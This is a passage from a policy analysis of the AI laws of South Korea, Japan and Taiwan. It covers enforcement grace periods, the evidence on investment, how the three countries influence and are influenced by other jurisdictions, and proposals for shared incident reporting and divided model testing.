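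Korea is the only one of the three where this question arises, and there is little data. In December 2025, a month before the Act took effect, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups. The Stimson Center reports that 98% of them did not feel ready to comply. This figure measures how start-ups felt before the duties began, when they had an interest in persuading the government to delay. At least one lawmaker had proposed postponing the Act until January 2029.

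There is no comparable figure for what companies have done since, and the ministry has largely suspended the investigations through which it would find out. It could still learn a good deal without using its legal powers. For example, an official could check online whether the hundred most popular chatbots in Korea tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat the check every six months.

Frederico Costa, head of Asia-Pacific AI policy at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), thinks Korea has taken the right steps in the right order. As Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reports in *"같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*, Costa told a conference in Seoul on 6 October that a first year of guidance gave the government and companies time to make the duties workable. AWS sells AI services across the region, so it benefits from a mild first year.

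A survey by the research firm Strand Partners, which Costa cited, gives a reason for doubt. It found that European companies unsure of their regulatory duties planned to invest about 20% less in AI than companies that were sure. The two groups may differ in other ways, since a company without lawyers is probably also smaller and more cautious. But if uncertainty does hold back investment, the Korean grace period only partly solves the problem. It removes the fines for now but leaves companies unsure what the rules require, because the ministry has still not adopted its detailed notices.

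The Stimson Center recommends that Korea phase in enforcement and raise its fines rather than extend the grace period. The ministry could start with the duties that are easiest to understand, such as telling users about AI and appointing a local representative. These are the two duties for which it can fine violators without first issuing an order. Leaving the high-impact rules until later would spare companies from penalties over questions the ministry has not answered, and the first few cases would show whether companies had been complying.

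### Investment and adoption

Governments in all three countries are spending heavily on AI. According to ITIF, Korea's government planned an AI budget of 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won the year before. The Stimson Center also reports a fund of 763.2 billion won for AI, chips, displays and other technologies. Taiwan has its four-year plan of more than NT$130 billion. But governments could have spent the same money under a strict law, so these figures don't show whether light rules led companies to invest more.

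Japan has the longest record of light-touch governance, and it is not encouraging. It relied on voluntary guidelines from 2019, yet by 2025 it had fallen further behind in AI use and private investment. Large companies are adopting AI quickly, so the slow growth seems to be mainly among smaller firms, which are more likely to be held back by a lack of staff and money than by fear of regulation.

The international survey that the government used to justify the bill also makes it hard to argue that light rules are what gets people to use AI. Generative AI use was far more common in China than in Japan, although China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023. Germany, which is subject to the EU's much stricter law, was also well ahead of Japan, though most of the EU's duties had not yet begun to apply when Japan drafted its bill. These comparisons can't show that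 strict rules help, since countries differ in language, wages and much else.

Costa cited a second figure from the same research, that European companies spend about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance. That seems to include all regulation, from privacy to cybersecurity, so it does not measure the cost of an AI law. Costa was also more concerned with differences between countries than with strictness, arguing that rebuilding the same service for each market costs a company more than any single country's rules. If that is right, a small state would gain more by copying a large neighbour's requirements, even fairly demanding ones, than by writing its own mild rules.

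Korea's law has not obviously driven any companies away. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after the National Assembly passed the Act. But the maximum fines were low and the ministry was already promising to defer them, so a company's decision to enter Korea at that time is weak evidence of how it would respond to serious penalties. Investment figures can't support either side of the debate until they cover several years in the three countries and in similar places without such laws.

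### What other governments take from the three laws

Costa says that AWS often cites Korea as an important lesson when it talks to governments drafting their own AI rules. AWS recommends Korea's timetable, under which duties become law before they are enforced. Taiwan's industry instead saw the disputes over the Korean law's definitions as a reason to regulate less.

*Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), makes the boldest claim for a light-touch law. It presents the Act's 20 articles as a balance between citizens' needs, national development, cultural values and competitiveness. The Act could appeal to other governments because it creates no new regulator, needs no compute threshold that officials must keep revising, and lets each ministry handle AI in the field it already knows.

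But a government that wants light rules doesn't have to pass a law. Singapore uses frameworks instead of a single law, and India applies its existing laws, as Kim Dong-won notes. Compared with India's approach, Taiwan's Act adds named bodies, a common method for classifying risk, and a deadline of January 2028 for bringing other laws into line, which is probably the part most worth copying.

Taiwan's approach also depends on ministries that can already inspect and punish, because the Act does not give them that ability. A country with only a handful of bank inspectors that adopted the same 20 articles would get the committee and the principles without the enforcement. No country would get a way to deal with a foreign frontier model, because Taiwan does not have one itself. No Taiwanese ministry appears to have published a classification yet, so other governments would be copying a design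 that nobody has seen in operation. Taiwan's approach is therefore a poor model for governing advanced AI, though a reasonable one for organising a government's own work on AI.

So far there is better evidence that other jurisdictions have influenced the three countries than that the three have influenced others. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads Korea's AI law association, told Lee and Nam that the government might draw on the EU's specific criteria when it amends the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Japan's working group studied the EU's and California's thresholds and penalties. AWS's conversations with other governments are much weaker evidence of influence abroad than a foreign parliament adopting a Korean, Japanese or Taiwanese clause would be.

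### Acting together

Smaller states could gain leverage by asking developers for the same information in the same form. At present their demands, and those of larger jurisdictions, differ even on how soon a developer must report a serious incident:

| Jurisdiction | First report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
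| New York | 72 hours | From 2027 |
| South Korea | 24 hours | Draft notice |
| Japan | No deadline yet | Outline of a bill |
| Australia | "Rapid", with no deadline yet | Announced plan |
| Taiwan | No duty | None proposed in the Act |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a common questionnaire on general safety practices for companies that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, and publishes their answers. This saves companies work, but as with any voluntary scheme, a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

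Costa proposes building on common standards, such as ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of the American standards institute NIST. Taiwan's risk framework already refers companies to the ISO standard. That standard would suit a vendor of loan-screening software, which could show one certificate to banks in several countries. It would be less useful for a frontier model, because it covers how a company manages AI and does not measure whether a particular model can break into a hospital's network.

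A more effective step would be for each country to pass the same short law requiring any developer with local users to send the government a copy of every safety assessment and incident report it gives to regulators in the EU, the United States or elsewhere. This would add almost no cost for developers. Korea would then see assessments of models below its compute threshold if the EU had required them, and Taiwan would learn of incidents without setting up a frontier regulator. The law would not cover an incident that happened only in Taiwan, for example, so each country would still need its own reporting rule.

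Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Australia together have about 225 million people, half as many as the EU. A developer might ignore one of them but would find it expensive to ignore all four. Joint action would also make it harder for Washington to single out one government in a trade dispute, a risk that particularly worries Korea. Identical national laws would suit Taiwan better than a treaty, because it is not a member of the UN or the OECD and has formal diplomatic relations with few states.

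Cooperation would also help with testing. Japan's plan mentions exchanges on evaluation with the American and British institutes, and collecting and sharing information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If institutes divided the work, with one testing a model's hacking abilities and another its knowledge of biological weapons, even a small institute could contribute and see the full results. Developers would have to agree to this sharing, or the law would have to allow it, because a company that lets one institute examine an unreleased model will probably want to control who else sees the findings. Anthropic, at least, has asked Japan to accept a single evaluation across several countries.

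Japan is the best placed of the three to propose such arrangements. It started the Hiroshima process, runs a group of countries that support it, and promised in its July 2026 plan to host an international AI summit "at an early date", though it has not announced when. Its bill could reach parliament before the summit. If the bill sets a reporting format that other countries can copy, they will have something concrete to discuss there.
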